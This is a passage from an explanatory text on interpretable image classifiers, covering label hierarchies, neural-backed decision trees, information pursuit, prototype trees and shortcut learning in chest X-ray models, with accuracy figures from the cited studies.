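They also let a flat network give a vaguer answer when it is unsure. If the user requires a probability of at least 0.57, the network above can't answer "cat" but can answer "animal". Valmadre (2022) found in *Hierarchical Classification at Multiple Operating Points* that a plain flat softmax beat classifiers that work down from the top of a tree at every setting of the trade-off between being right and being specific. The top-down classifiers did relatively well only on classes that were missing from the training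 data.

Summing class probabilities into group probabilities doesn't change a flat classifier's label, but choosing the label one level at a time can. *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically* (2017) describes a procedure that picks the most probable group at the broadest level, then the most probable subgroup within it, and so on until it reaches a single class. If the probabilities were 0.40 for cat, 0.05 for dog, 0.30 for car and 0.25 for truck, a flat classifier would answer "cat". The procedure would first choose "vehicle", which has a total probability of 0.55, and then "car".

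### Does a label tree change the mistakes?

A flat network's training loss treats all wrong answers alike. If the image shows a cat, the loss is the same whether the network gives a 30% probability to "dog" or to "truck", as long as the probability of "cat" is unchanged. Bertinetto and colleagues measured the severity of a mistake by how far up the tree one must go to reach a group that contains both the right and the wrong class. They report that ImageNet networks made far fewer mistakes over the years, but that the severity of the remaining mistakes hardly changed.

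To change this, they split the usual loss along the tree and gave less weight to the steps further from the root. For the photograph above, the loss for "cat" is −ln 0.559 = 0.58, which splits into 0.53 for "animal" and 0.05 for "cat, given animal". With equal weights, the sum is the ordinary loss, so drawing the tree doesn't affect training either. Only unequal weights do. They also tested a classifier from YOLOv2, an object detector from Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi, which has a separate softmax for each set of siblings in the tree. These are results for 608 ImageNet classes:

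| | Images misclassified | Average severity of a mistake | Average severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| YOLOv2's tree of softmaxes | 34.2% | 6.94 | 2.38 |
| Weighted loss, strong setting | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |

The strong setting made the average mistake less severe, partly by adding mild mistakes, but the average severity over all images got worse. A weak setting did better on photographs of 1,010 plant and animal species, where it lowered the average severity of a mistake from 2.43 to 2.33 and left the error rate at 44.0%.

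Comparisons at equal accuracy avoid this problem. In *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025), a flat and a hierarchical model each got the species wrong on 67 of 219 images of diatoms, microscopic algae. The hierarchical model named a species from the right genus in 62 of its errors, compared with 45 for the flat one. *H²EDL* (2026) found a smaller difference on aircraft. Its model named the right manufacturer in 46.2% of its errors, compared with 38.9% for a flat network of about the same accuracy. So a label tree can make errors less serious, which a biologist may find valuable, but this doesn't reveal what the network does with any particular image.

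The choice of tree matters too. When Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the tree at random and trained networks to keep their mistakes within its groups, the networks did much worse than with the original tree. Presumably the images in a random group have too little in common for a network to learn the group.

### Coarse answers from earlier layers

In *B-CNN*, Zhu and Bain (2017) tried to match the levels of a label tree to the layers of a CNN by attaching small side networks, called branches, to its middle. For CIFAR-10, the first branch distinguished animals from means of transport, the second distinguished groups such as pets and medium-sized animals, and the last layer chose among the ten classes. When all three outputs had about equal weight in training, their accuracies were 96.3%, 86.7% and 82.2%.

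Zhu and Bain changed these weights during training to get the best final accuracy. At first, 98% of the weight was on the broadest level. It then moved to the middle level and on to the classes, and for the last part of training all of it was on the classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, this raised one network's accuracy from 51.0% to 57.6%. A VGG-16 already trained on ImageNet gained less, from 62.9% to 64.4%. The researchers also stopped training early and didn't vary the training images, so the tree may have helped mainly because the networks had learned little by other means.

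They describe the result as more interpretable, but it fails the overwriting test because the last layer does not receive the branches' answers. Changing "animal" to "transport" in the first branch would not change the final label, and the network can report "transport" and "cat" for the same photograph. Once the weights reach 0, 0 and 1, the network is an ordinary flat CNN with two extra outputs, which training no longer corrects even though the layers that feed them continue to change.

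In *Combined Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks for Hierarchical Classification of Images*, Koo, Klabjan and Utke (2018) connected the levels by passing features from successive layers to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information from each step to the next. It outputs a path such as "mall, parking lot, booth". On about 36,000 test images from an insurance company, their best version got 80.5% of the individual labels right, compared with 71.3% for VGG-16. Accuracy on whole paths rose only from 64.0% to 65.3%. The recurrent network reads the sequence in both directions, so the features intended for "booth" also affect the choice of "mall", and the network does not choose the labels in the order a user reads them.

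### Generalists and specialists

HD-CNN, introduced by Zhicheng Yan and colleagues in 2015, uses a coarse classifier to estimate the probability of each group and a specialist classifier for each group to estimate the probabilities of the classes within it. The score for "cat" is the probability of "animal" times the animal specialist's probability of "cat". This calculation resembles the redrawn tree, but in HD-CNN the first factor comes from a part of the network that learned to recognise groups, and overwriting it would change the result. HD-CNN still computes a score for every class before it chooses one, so the specialists' probabilities can outweigh a mistake about the group.

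Kang, Gorges and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hierarchy-Aware Deep Learning for the Recognition of Tironian Notes*, compared this design with a flat classifier and with a deeper tree that has a small classifier at every inner node. Tironian notes are an ancient Latin shorthand with thousands of signs, many of which look alike. The networks learned from clean drawings and modern handwriting, and the researchers then tested them on a medieval manuscript, before and after further training on 117 signs from it. All the trees came from clustering the signs by visual similarity. The table shows the percentage of manuscript signs that each design recognised (Swin is a transformer):

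| | Flat | HD-CNN | Deeper tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, before | 36.3 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| ConvNeXt, before | 40.4 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| Swin, before | 43.8 | 45.4 | 43.8 |
| ResNet18, after | 68.7 | 67.2 | 48.3 |
| ConvNeXt, after | 79.1 | 66.4 | 71.8 |
| Swin, after | 82.1 | 75.8 | 69.9 |

Before the extra training, the best HD-CNN led the best flat classifier by 1.6 points, or about ten signs. Afterwards, the flat classifier was ahead with every network, by up to 20 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that the deeper tree suffered because it makes a real sequence of decisions, so a wrong choice near the top confines the answer to the wrong part of the tree.

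### Neural-backed decision trees

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) wanted a sequence of decisions without this drawback. Their neural-backed decision tree, or NBDT, keeps every layer of an existing network and replaces only the last step, which picks the class with the highest logit.

The tree comes from the network's own weights. The final linear layer holds one list of weights per class, and classes with similar lists get similar logits from the same image. A clustering program joins the most similar classes first, then joins the resulting groups, until a single tree contains them all. Each inner node receives the average of the weight lists of all the classes below it. If x stands for the features of an image, the score of the node above "cat" and "dog" is

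x · (w_cat + w_dog) / 2 = (logit of cat + logit of dog) / 2

so the score of a group is simply the average of its logits. At every node, a softmax over the children's scores gives the probability of each branch. With the four logits used above:

| Node | Scores of its children | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Root | animal 2.5, vehicle 3.0 | 0.38, 0.62 |
| Animal | cat 4, dog 1 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Vehicle | car 3.1, truck 2.9 | 0.55, 0.45 |

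There are two ways to get a label from this tree. Hard inference follows the more probable branch at each node, so it goes to "vehicle" and then "car", even though "cat" has the highest logit. Soft inference multiplies the probabilities along every path and picks the leaf with the largest product. "Cat" gets 0.38 × 0.95 = 0.36 and "car" gets 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34, so the answer is "cat". The near-certain choice of "cat" over "dog" makes up for the lower probability of its branch at the root. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), a classifier of human activities, also multiplies along paths so that later levels can correct an early mistake.

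The correction makes the explanation harder to read. The path for this photograph is "animal (38%), then cat (95%)", and its first step has a lower probability than the alternative. Soft inference compares all four leaves before choosing, as flat classification does, but with different scores. Of the two inference methods, only hard inference makes one decision after another.

Adding up the flat probabilities gives "animal" 59%, while the NBDT gives it 38% from the same logits. The sum is large if any one animal fits well. The NBDT's average also depends on how badly the other animals fit, so in a photograph of a cat, the low "dog" logit counts against "animal". It would therefore be wrong to read "animal (38%)" as the chance that the picture shows an animal.

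Both versions of the tree run after the CNN has finished and use only its logits, not the image. The tree can show that "animal" was a close call, but unlike a classifier that runs a new test on the image at each step, it can't show what in the photograph made it close.

### Training the network to suit the tree

An NBDT built on an ordinary trained network works badly. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a ResNet18 dropped from 75.9% to 61.9% with soft inference and to 57.6% with hard inference. The tree and the flat network must therefore have labeled at least 14% of the images differently, so the tree would be a poor explanation of the original network. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found the same problem in models that compare an image with all class names at once. The researchers expected most errors in walking down a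 tree to occur near the leaves. Those errors did account for much of the lost accuracy, but a large gap remained when there were many classes, and the researchers concluded that walking down the tree did not faithfully reproduce the flat comparison.

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues therefore train the network further with what they call the tree supervision loss:

loss = β · (−ln of the flat probability of the correct class) + ω · (−ln of its path probability)

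The weight ω starts at zero and grows, because class weights mean little early in training, while β shrinks. If the photograph above does show a cat, the gradients of the two terms for each logit are:

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat term | −0.44 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Tree term | −0.36 | −0.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient. The flat term slightly lowers the "dog" logit because "dog" is a wrong answer, while the tree term raises it because a higher "dog" logit makes "animal" more probable. Over many images, this pushes the network to give all animals something in common that vehicles lack, which the root decision can use to separate the two groups.

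After this training, the tree was about as accurate as the network it replaced. On ImageNet, an NBDT based on EfficientNet scored 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the original. Results for a WideResNet, another CNN, separate the effect of the tree from the effect of the training:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, flat | 97.62 | 82.09 | 67.65 |
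| NBDT, soft inference | 97.55 | 82.97 | 67.72 |
| NBDT, hard inference | 97.55 | 82.21 | 64.39 |
| Flat output after tree training | not reported | 82.87 | 68.51 |

The NBDT seems to beat the original network on the two larger sets of classes. But the extra training also improved the network's flat output. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the improved flat output beat the tree by 0.8 points when the tree used soft inference and by about 4 when it used hard inference. In this experiment, taking decisions strictly in order therefore didn't reduce accuracy with ten classes, but noticeably reduced it with two hundred.

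### What the nodes stand for

Trees built from a network's weights were more accurate than trees built from WordNet. With a ResNet18, they scored 77.1% against 74.1% on CIFAR-100, and 64.2% against 60.3% on TinyImageNet. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to WordNet grouping classes by meaning instead of appearance. WordNet puts birds with cats, for example, but a photograph of a bird in the sky looks more like one of an aeroplane.

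This advantage makes the tree harder to explain, because groups formed by clustering have no names. The software names each group with the closest WordNet term that covers all its classes, so the parent of "cat" and "dog" becomes "mammal", but the network may have grouped them for another reason. Some nodes in the CIFAR-100 tree appear to stand for a blue background or a cylindrical shape, for which WordNet has no suitable noun. The grouping also depends on the network. In the tree of a less accurate ResNet, aeroplanes, cats and frogs formed one group.

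NBDT proposes testing a guess about what a node distinguishes by collecting images of classes the network has never seen and counting how many go down the expected branch. For a node that seemed to separate animals from vehicles, 80% to 95% of the new images did. But 88% of seashore photographs run through a tree ended up among vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly as ships, though they contained no ships. The "vehicle" node had evidently learned to treat water as evidence of a vehicle. The path "vehicle, then ship" would look reasonable for a photograph of a real ship, so it would hide this shortcut.

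### Do the paths help people?

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues considered a model interpretable if people can tell when it has made a sizable mistake, a definition they took from Poursabzi-Sangdeh's study of apartment prices. They ran three surveys with networks trained on CIFAR-10.

In the first, people saw three images and had to identify the one the network had misclassified. One group saw heat maps and class probabilities. The other saw the path through the tree with its probabilities, such as "animal (90%), then mammal (95%)", but without the last step. Each group gave 600 answers, of which 237 were correct with the paths and 87 with the heat maps. If each answer picked one image of three, guessing would have produced about 200 correct answers. The paths therefore helped modestly, with 39.5% correct, and the nearly threefold improvement the researchers report is mainly due to the heat-map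 group doing far worse than chance. Either something that group saw led them to the wrong image, or the survey allowed answers that don't fit this calculation.

The paths could not have exposed every mistake, since about 37% of the NBDT's errors happened at the final step, which people didn't see. Unlike the heat maps, the paths also named groups in words, which weakens the comparison. People may have noticed a mistake because the screen showed "animal" next to a picture of a lorry, and a flat network could supply the same words by adding up its probabilities for the classes in each group. Showing paths made this way to a third group of people would have tested whether the tree itself contributed anything, much as Nguyen and colleagues tested heat maps against a program that ignored the classifier.

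The second survey used images so blurred that people identified only 27% of them unaided. Participants then saw two conflicting predictions, one from an ordinary network with a heat map and one from an NBDT with its path. Each was right in 30% of cases, and in the other 40% both were wrong. People agreed with the NBDT in 52% of their answers and with the ordinary network in 28%. Since the two were equally reliable, this difference is better described as persuasion than as the improvement in trust the researchers report. People got 42.5% of the images right, more than the 30% they would have scored by always following one network, so they didn't simply defer. But the published totals don't show whether they followed the NBDT more often when it was right, which sound trust would require.

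In the third survey, people chose which of two "experts" they trusted more on images that both networks had given the same label. One expert explained the label with a Grad-CAM heat map and the other with a path. Of the 374 people who chose one of them, 65.9% preferred the path. The share rose to 73.5% on images that both networks had misclassified, although a useful explanation of a wrong answer should make people more suspicious of it.

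## How else can a classifier decide step by step, and what does it cost?

The steps of a neural-backed decision tree compare scores that the CNN has already computed, so they can't show what in the photograph led to each choice. Other classifiers check the image for something new at each step, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly, and use the result to choose what to check next.

### Choosing the most informative question

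Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced information pursuit in 1996 to track roads in satellite images. It needs a list of questions about the image and some way of answering them. It starts with the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the label most, gets the answer, and repeats the calculation with what it now knows. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, write the rule as

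first question = the q that maximises I(q(X); Y)

next question = the q that maximises I(q(X); Y | answers so far)

where X is the image, Y is the label, q(X) is the answer to question q, and I is mutual information.

Suppose that cat, dog, car and truck are equally likely. The uncertainty is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of four classes. "Is it an animal?" leaves two equally likely classes whatever the answer, so 1 bit remains and the question provides 1 bit of information. "Is it a cat?" identifies the class if the answer is yes, which happens a quarter of the time. If the answer is no, three classes remain, with an uncertainty of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so this question provides 0.81 bits. Information pursuit therefore starts with the animal question. If the answer is yes, "Is it a cat?" provides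 1 bit and "Is it a truck?" provides none.

These values assume that the answers are always right. If a network gets "Is it an animal?" wrong 10% of the time, the question gives only 0.53 bits of information, and an error-free "Is it a cat?" becomes the better choice. Allowing for errors also lets the classifier recover from them. After an unreliable "yes", cat and dog have probabilities of 45% each and car and truck 5% each, so later answers can still make "car" the most likely class, whereas a strict tree would have ruled it out at the first step.

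Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the method on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, using a CNN to answer questions about 312 attributes such as bill shape and wing colour. For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, the first five answers established that the bird had a perching shape, an all-purpose bill and a yellow belly, but no yellow on its throat or upperparts. That left four likely species. The answer to a question about a black breast made two of them unlikely, and the answer to one about the colour of the back made a third unlikely. After nine questions, the model gave the remaining species a probability of 99%.

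On average it used the answers to 14.7 questions and identified the right species 76.73% of the time. All 312 answers would have raised this only to 76.80%. An ordinary decision tree that used the same attributes scored 68.80%. Such a tree estimates how useful a question is from the training photographs that match the answers so far, and these soon run out. Even if all 11,788 photographs in CUB were available for training, ten even splits would leave about 12 in each branch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this by training a generative model, which learns how probable the answers are for each species, and using it to calculate how useful each question is.

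They also compared information pursuit with heat maps. On handwritten digits, where each question reveals a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, information pursuit needed about five patches. Another model then classified the digit from those patches alone, or from the same number of patches that a heat map scored highest. It was right 96.78% of the time with information pursuit, 87.98% with DeepSHAP and 78.48% with integrated gradients. On pictures of clothing, DeepSHAP did better, with 88.36% against 85.60% for information pursuit. The test favours information pursuit because it picks patches to identify the label, while a heat map is supposed to mark what a particular network used, which may not be the best evidence in the image.

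### Training a network to ask

The generative model is slow, taking about 47 seconds to choose each question on handwritten digits. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with two networks and cut the time to 0.11 seconds. One network, the querier, takes the answers so far and picks the next question. The other, the classifier, takes all the answers, including the new one, and gives a probability for each class.

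Each training step starts with the answers to a random set of questions. The querier adds one more question, and training adjusts both networks' weights to lower the usual loss, without calculating mutual information. The paper proves that a perfect pair of networks would choose the same questions as information pursuit, because the answer that reveals most about the label also lowers the expected loss most. Real networks only approximate this. Later in training, the querier's own choices replace the random sets, so that both networks are trained on the kind of sequences that occur in use. The questions stop when one class is probable enough or when further answers no longer reduce the uncertainty.

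| Images | Questions available | Asked on average | Accuracy on stopping | Accuracy with all answers | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 312 attributes | 18.8 | 75.2% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49 patches | 9.8 | 93.6% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49 patches | 12.8 | 75.2% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 676 patches | 19.4 | 87.2% | 87.6% | 96.7% |

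The table shows how much of the loss comes from changing the input and how much from stopping early. On birds, the method loses 7.5 points compared with an ordinary network, 6.4 from replacing the photograph with a list of attributes and 1.1 from stopping early. On clothing, nearly all the loss comes from reducing the pictures to pure black and white, which makes the patches easy to read but a coat hard to tell from a shirt. On CIFAR-100, the patches together cover the whole image in full colour, and most of the loss, 3.6 of 4.6 points, comes from stopping early.

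Patches preserve accuracy but explain less than attributes. In one CIFAR-10 example, the first patch showed a dog's snout and made "cat" the most probable label. After later patches, which included the left ear, the network gave "dog" a probability above 99%. A user can see which patches the network used and when its prediction changed. But each answer consists of raw pixels, which a CNN turns into probabilities, so it remains unclear why the snout suggested a cat. The evidence is also not always brief, since ten patches of 8 by 8 pixels can cover 640 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

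Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the sequence of questions and answers a complete explanation because the prediction depends on nothing else. The sequence would pass the overwriting test, since changing an answer can change both the next question and the label. However, one neural network still weighs the attributes, and another detects them in the photograph. The second was trained on the kind of cleaned labels that Saralajew and colleagues criticised, so it may report a yellow belly because it recognised the species from the bird's head.

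### Who writes the questions?

Information pursuit is limited by its list of questions, and people had to label thousands of bird photographs to make the CUB list usable. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) instead learned the list through training. They started with about 300,000 candidate questions written by language models and selected fewer than 1,000 for each task. The answers come from CLIP, a vision-language model that represents texts and images as points in one space, with matching ones close together. Training moves each question's point to lower the loss, then replaces it with the nearest candidate, so every question remains readable. On all six image collections they tried, the learned lists gave higher accuracy than lists a language model had written for the task.

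In their jellyfish example, CLIP answers "yes" to "spaghetti-like strands", "no" to "lizard", "yes" to "swims", "no" to a quacking duck and "yes" to "anemone". This leaves jellyfish and sea anemone as the main candidates. After a "yes" to "UFO", the classifier chooses jellyfish, whose body is shaped like a flying saucer. The "anemone" answer is false, but it still helped. The classifier learns from the answers CLIP actually gives, so "anemone" may have come to mean something like "has tentacles". Correcting that answer to "no" could make the prediction worse.

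Whether CLIP answers "yes" to a question also depends on the other questions on the list. Kolek and colleagues measure how well the image matches every question, rescale the scores so that the worst match is 0 and the best is 1, and count anything above 0.5 as a "yes". Suppose the scores range from 0.10 to 0.30 and "swims" scores 0.22. Its rescaled score is 0.6, so the answer is "yes". If someone adds a question that scores 0.40, the rescaled score for "swims" drops to 0.4 and the answer becomes "no". Kolek and colleagues consider CLIP's unreliable answers the main limitation of their method. They still use yes-or-no answers because intermediate scores could leak extra information.

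### Looking for one part at a time

A prototype tree needs no written questions. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, placed one prototype, in the sense of ProtoPNet, at each inner node of a binary tree. Their model, ProtoTree, in effect asks at each node whether the image contains a part like this one. It finds the position in the CNN's last feature maps that is closest to the prototype and calculates

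probability of "present" = e^(−distance)

A distance of 0.2 gives a 0.82 probability of taking the matching branch, and a distance of 1 gives 0.37. If a photograph matches "blue back" at a distance of 0.2 and then "long bill" at 0.3, it reaches the leaf at the end of that path with probability 0.82 × 0.74 = 0.61. Each leaf holds its own set of class probabilities. During training, the model averages these over all leaves, weighting each leaf by the probability of reaching it. After training, the researchers remove branches whose leaves give all classes similar probabilities, and replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image.

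On CUB this left 202 prototypes, and a typical photograph passed about eight of them. ProtoTree classified 82.2% of photographs correctly, compared with 79.2% reported for ProtoPNet, which used 2,000 prototypes. The comparison is not quite fair, since ProtoTree used a larger CNN that had already been trained on photographs of plants and animals. Averaging five trees raised accuracy to 87.2%, but a user may then have to follow as many as 45 decisions.

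Following only the more probable branch at each node hardly changed ProtoTree's results. Accuracy was 82.07%, and 98.7% of photographs got the same label as with the weighted average. The neural-backed tree lost over three points of accuracy from the same switch on a set of 200 classes. ProtoTree's advantage is that it trains its nodes to make these decisions from the start, whereas the neural-backed tree has to be built from a network that learned to compare classes.

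Early errors still carry forward. If all eight decisions have to be right, each must be right about 97.6% of the time to reach 82% accuracy overall. At 95% each, overall accuracy would be only 66%. One likely source of error is that the tree treats a part it cannot find as absent, so a kingfisher with its bill behind a branch takes the same route as a bird with a short bill. Information pursuit could give less weight to an answer about a hidden part, which is not possible in a tree that follows a single branch.

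The prototypes may also show the background instead of the bird. One tree separated gray catbirds from black terns by looking for a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around them. Another used a sky background as a step towards identifying a white-breasted nuthatch. An advantage of the tree is that people can see such shortcuts. But Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the root, which affect every later decision, were sometimes unclear, probably because a single patch has to divide all the species into two groups. Prototype trees also do not necessarily help people catch errors. HIVE's participants, some of whom used a prototype tree, tended to accept wrong predictions.

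### Prototypes for groups

*Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) arranges 15 ImageNet classes in a predefined tree of named groups instead of letting training choose the splits. Each group has its own prototypes for telling its members apart. For a photograph of a capuchin monkey, one set of comparisons supports "animal", another "primate" and a third "capuchin". The probability of each class is the product of the probabilities along its path, as in soft inference.

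Splitting the evidence this way means each prototype has to distinguish between fewer classes. One ambulance prototype responded to lettering, including the label on a wine bottle. A flat network could therefore mistake a bottle for an ambulance. In a step-by-step classifier, the prototype only has to separate ambulances from other vehicles such as pickups and sports cars, so its response to lettering does little harm as long as an earlier step has recognised that a bottle is not a vehicle.

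The model averaged 82.61% accuracy, compared with 81.60% for a flat prototype network and 82.19% for VGG-16. However, its convolutional layers started from the best of five VGG-16 networks, which scored 84.93%, so adding the prototypes lowered accuracy by about 2.3 points. The researchers also hoped that the model would place objects from new classes in the right broad group. It did so 62.16% of the time, while VGG-16 reached 62.31% when the researchers simply added up its class probabilities. The model classified 61% of forklifts as vehicles, although the training set contained none, and in one example the strongest evidence was a wheel. It therefore helped to explain classifications but did not generalise better than VGG-16.

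### Trees fitted to a finished network

All these designs make the label depend on the steps. Another approach keeps the original CNN and fits a tree to it afterwards. The simplest version trains the tree to reproduce the CNN's labels, which can succeed even if the tree and the CNN use different evidence. Suppose a CNN identifies kingfishers by the river in the background, and 95 of 100 kingfisher photographs show both a river and a long bill. A tree that checks for a long bill would agree with the CNN on at least those 95, but its explanation would be wrong for all of them. Testing on photographs of kingfishers away from water would reveal the problem, but testing on more photographs of the same kind would not.

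Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, tried to get closer to the CNN's reasons by building the tree from gradients instead of labels. For each image they approximate the class's logit as

logit ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + b

where x₁ is the strength of the first unit in the last convolutional layer, g₁ is its weight for this image, calculated from the gradients, and b is a constant. The weights differ between images because different ReLUs are active. The tree starts with a separate node for each image of the class, and the computer then merges nodes step by step. A node near the root describes what the CNN relies on in many images, and one near the leaves describes a few unusual cases. Standing birds might share a node in which units for the head matter most, and flying birds one in which units for the wings do.

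This tree groups explanations and does not make decisions. Moving down a branch gives a more specific description of a prediction that the CNN has already made, so overwriting a step would not change the prediction. The weights also have the same limits as gradients. The method doesn't suit every CNN. Zhang and colleagues first train the network with an extra loss that pushes each unit in the last convolutional layer to respond to a single part of an object, then have people name those parts. Without the extra loss, a branch labelled "head" might depend on a polysemantic unit.

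### Objects first, then the scene

A simpler method classifies scenes in two steps. A detector first lists the objects in the photograph, and a second classifier names the scene from the list. For example, it might classify "bed, lamp, wardrobe" as "bedroom". The second classifier can be a short set of rules because its input is a few words instead of 150,528 pixel values. *Interpretable by Design* suggests a related use of information pursuit, in which trained classifiers answer questions about which objects are present and how they are related.

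People can check the first step by eye, since the detector draws a box around each object, and can test the second by deleting "bed" from the list to see whether the answer changes. This is easier than judging whether a bird's bill counts as "all-purpose". However, the second step uses only the list, so if the detector misses the bed, the classifier may label a bedroom as a living room. Even a perfect list of tables, chairs and lamps may not distinguish a dining room from a restaurant, which can depend on how many tables there are and how they are arranged. Adding counts and positions would help, but would also make the rules longer. The detector is usually a CNN or a transformer, and the list doesn't explain why it detected a bed.

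### Concepts along a path, and models that were never trained for one

Three designs from 2026 (Concept Flow Models, HIL-CBM and hierarchical concept pursuit) use named concepts in a tree or a path. This lets each decision use only the concepts relevant to it, so an explanation of why a vehicle is a truck need not mention "whiskers". A path alone does not prevent leakage, because later steps may still receive the exact score for "wheels" instead of a plain yes or no.

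Large vision-language models can answer questions in plain language without special training, but they can be less accurate when they decide step by step. In a 2025 test on traffic signs, GPT-4o was right 65.97% of the time when it named the sign directly, but only 50.10% of the time when it was led through a decision tree. Errors can accumulate quickly in such a tree. With an 84% chance of answering each question correctly, a model would get four in a row right only about 50% of the time. A model that recognises a sign as a whole may also be worse at describing its border or symbol separately. Work from 2026 found that training such models on taxonomic steps helps, which suggests that part of the difficulty is that they are asked to follow steps they have not been trained on.

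The same pattern appears in CNNs, where the neural-backed tree worked badly until Wan, Dunlap and colleagues trained the network on the tree's decisions. The GPT-4o figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy a CNN would lose, since a CNN trained for traffic signs starts from different features and a fixed list of labels. Engineers also have more control over what a step means in a CNN, because they can build it so that the next stage receives only the answer "red border: yes". A vision-language model can usually still use the whole image after writing those words, so its written steps may have had little effect on its final answer.

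## What do these methods reveal about medical image classifiers?

Radiologists know what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, so they can judge whether the evidence a network uses is medically relevant. The best-documented findings about medical classifiers concern shortcuts. Heat maps helped find some of these, but stronger evidence came from testing networks on images from other hospitals and on edited images.

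### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a CNN on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

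The classifier also did better on the mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai images than on either part, with an AUC of 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's. This is probably because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would therefore do well on the mixture. About 91.5% of the images with a pneumonia label come from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without one come from NIH, so the rule correctly ranks a random pair of one labeled and one unlabeled image 0.915 × 0.80 ≈ 73% of the time. In another quarter of the pairs, both images come from the same hospital system, so the rule ties them and they count as half right. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

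A network could use this rule only if it could tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained a separate CNN to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Its class activation maps were bright at the corners of the image and over the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right. Most other parts of the image also indicated the correct hospital, perhaps because of differences in scanning or image compression. Because the maps come from this separate CNN, they show that the X-rays contain information about where they were taken, but not that the pneumonia classifier used it.

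The evidence for that came from another experiment. The researchers put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Every group had a pneumonia rate of 5% overall, but the cases were divided differently between the two systems:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
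| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital an image came from predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new images from the same hospitals, but none of this gain carried over to images from Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so it is unclear whether the networks trained on unbalanced data were worse there or only no better.

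Training at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another CNN identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, and made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with dark and light reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could have used the scanner type to help predict pneumonia. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images themselves.

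### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported CNNs that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this situation with 408 positive images, mostly cut out of scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

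Their networks had an AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but lost about half of their advantage over guessing on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images did similarly badly on the first collection, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The researchers also ruled out some other explanations for the drop. It was the same in simpler networks, and in the original design when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

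This test suggested that the networks relied on shortcuts, but it didn't show which ones. To find candidates, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images, here X-rays of patients without COVID-19. Some of the resulting maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the left–right markers, the bottom corners or the diaphragm. They also trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the markers and the edges of the image.

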